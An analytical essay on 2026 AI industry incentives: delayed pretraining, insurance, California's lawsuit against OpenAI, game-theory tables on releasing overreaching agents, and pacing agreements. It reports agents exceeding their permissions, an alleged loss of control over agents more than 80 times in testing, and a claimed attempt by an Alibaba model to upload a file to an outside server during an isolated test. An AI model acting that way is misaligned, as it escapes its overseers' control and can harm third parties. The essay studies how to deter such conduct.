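On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. It is too early to tell whether rivals will use the time to get ahead.

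The delay does not affect anything Anthropic already sells. Three weeks before announcing it, the company had released Fable 5.2, which it says can work independently for hours or days, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The next day it began presenting its planned share sale to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page. Like OpenAI in September, Anthropic slowed the development of future models while selling customers more autonomous ones.

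### Buyers, insurers and courts

A powerful buyer can penalize a developer for restricting how its AI is used. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic to remove its contract's bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defense secretary labeled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Fudan University. Anthropic went to court. Its quarterly revenue still more than tripled during the year, so other customers more than made up for the lost business.

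Private buyers could use their contracts to counter this selection. Anthropic already asks organizations that test its unreleased models to state the permitted actions in every prompt, confirm that each task is solvable, and end any run that goes out of bounds. It explains that without these measures, hacking tests create "selection pressure towards persistence and creativity" in working around obstacles. A bank could demand similar limits from the supplier of an agent and require the supplier to pay for each breach.

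Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular cost. Suppose an unauthorized action costs $1 million, and happens once in 50 years with a loosely supervised agent but once in 500 years with one that asks first. Premiums that just covered the losses would be $20,000 and $2,000 a year, so the loosely supervised agent would be worth using only if it saved its owner more than $18,000 a year in other costs. But an insurer can set different premiums only if it knows how often each agent oversteps in ordinary work, and most published rates come from tests designed to provoke overreach. An insurer that charged every customer the same premium would weaken the reason to choose the agent that asks first.

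In the most important legal case so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

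The suit could penalize conduct that customers can't, because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that was never offered for sale. It could also discourage companies from disclosing information, since California drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures. But California has also tried to deter silence by accusing OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

### When restraint by one company fails

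Suppose two equal companies each choose which of two agents to sell. One agent stays within its permissions, while the other finishes more work but sometimes exceeds them. The table gives invented yearly profits, with company A's first. "Holds back" means selling the careful agent, and "releases" means selling the overreaching one.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
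| A releases | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Developer A earns 3 more by releasing its overreaching agent, whether or not developer B releases one, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release. Each then earns 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if both held back, because accidents put off some buyers. If A holds back alone, it loses half its profit and B's overreaching agent takes most of the market.

Liability and distrust change A's choice as follows.

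| Condition | A's profit if B holds back (A holds back / releases) | A's profit if B releases (A holds back / releases) | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 / 13 | 5 / 8 | Release |
| Releasing brings an expected liability of 4 | 10 / 9 | 5 / 4 | Hold back |
| Buyers shift 4 in profit from an overreaching company to a careful one | 10 / 9 | 9 / 8 | Hold back |
| Buyers blame all agents, so both companies lose 2 if either releases | 10 / 11 | 3 / 6 | Release |

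Liability deters release here once the expected cost exceeds 3, such as a 20% chance of having to pay 20. Taking away only the extra profit would not be enough, because with the same 20% chance, A would expect to lose 0.6 of its gain of 3 and would still profit from releasing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. The state has also asked for damages, which could exceed those profits.

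Both companies also have to be liable. If only A is liable, A holds back and earns 5 while B releases the overreaching agent and earns 13, so the law protects A's customers but helps that agent spread.

Buyers' distrust can counter this selection only if they can tell which agents overstep. If they can't, a careful company shares the blame for its rival's accidents and gains nothing from its restraint. Publishing how often each agent takes actions nobody requested would therefore help careful companies as well as safety researchers.

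The companies could also restrain each other if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and then releases in every later round. A company that releases first gains 3 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it does worse overall if the chance of another round is always above 60%. If the other company needs an extra round to notice, the first company gains 3 twice, and the chance must be above about 77% for it to do worse. An agreement to hold back is therefore more stable if the companies can check on each other quickly.

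### Agreements and laws

Many employees of AI companies asked for such an arrangement in the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, and in August the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Legality matters because competitors who agree to limit what they sell may violate antitrust law.

In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development, and seek international cooperation. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit the evaluators, who could help reveal sooner that a company has broken an agreement. So far, however, there is no agreement on pace for them to check.

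The White House accord of September 29 is also weak because it is not binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside audits. A promise without a penalty changes none of the numbers in the two-company example, unless breaking it damages a company's reputation with buyers.

Legislation could impose penalties, but it mostly regulates autonomy indirectly. The EU's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, though lawmakers have postponed this requirement until at least December 2027. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets a general limit on what an agent may do without asking.

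These efforts had not visibly slowed product releases by December. The three largest US laboratories all released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November. Fable 5.2 was the first model of its class that Anthropic had released since Amodei called for a slowdown (Infostart, *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt*, 2026).

### Whether restraint only helps less careful companies

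Critics of unilateral restraint argue that it leaves the market to companies that care less about safety. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this properly. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, a company that stopped all progress for 11 days would fall about 6% behind a rival, and one that stopped for six weeks would fall about 21% behind. Both figures are upper limits, because OpenAI and Anthropic continued other work during their pauses. Gaps of that size seem unlikely to drive many customers away, especially those who would find it hard to switch. A year's pause, however, would leave a company with agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as its rival's.

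Limiting what an agent can do without permission may hurt a company's business less than pausing training. A company that makes its agent ask before payments can still improve the underlying model, and it may lose only the customers who mind being asked. However, the disadvantage lasts as long as the rule does, and OpenAI has already made dots ask less often.

The critics' opponents reply that reputation and law also affect which companies succeed, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents led to a lawsuit, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra caused no known loss of customers. But Anthropic lost government business because it refused to drop its restrictions, and Muse and dots spread quickly amid alarming news about agents. Customers of any kind also have little reason to penalize companies for harm to others.

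Foreign competitors may escape some of these pressures. Alibaba, which did not sign the accord, released Qwen4-Max on November 16 at $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $8 for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A low price doesn't mean a company is careless, but the Vanguard USA also reports the AI company Cohere's claim that an earlier Alibaba model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. California could sue a foreign company that harmed its residents, but would have more trouble getting internal records from abroad.
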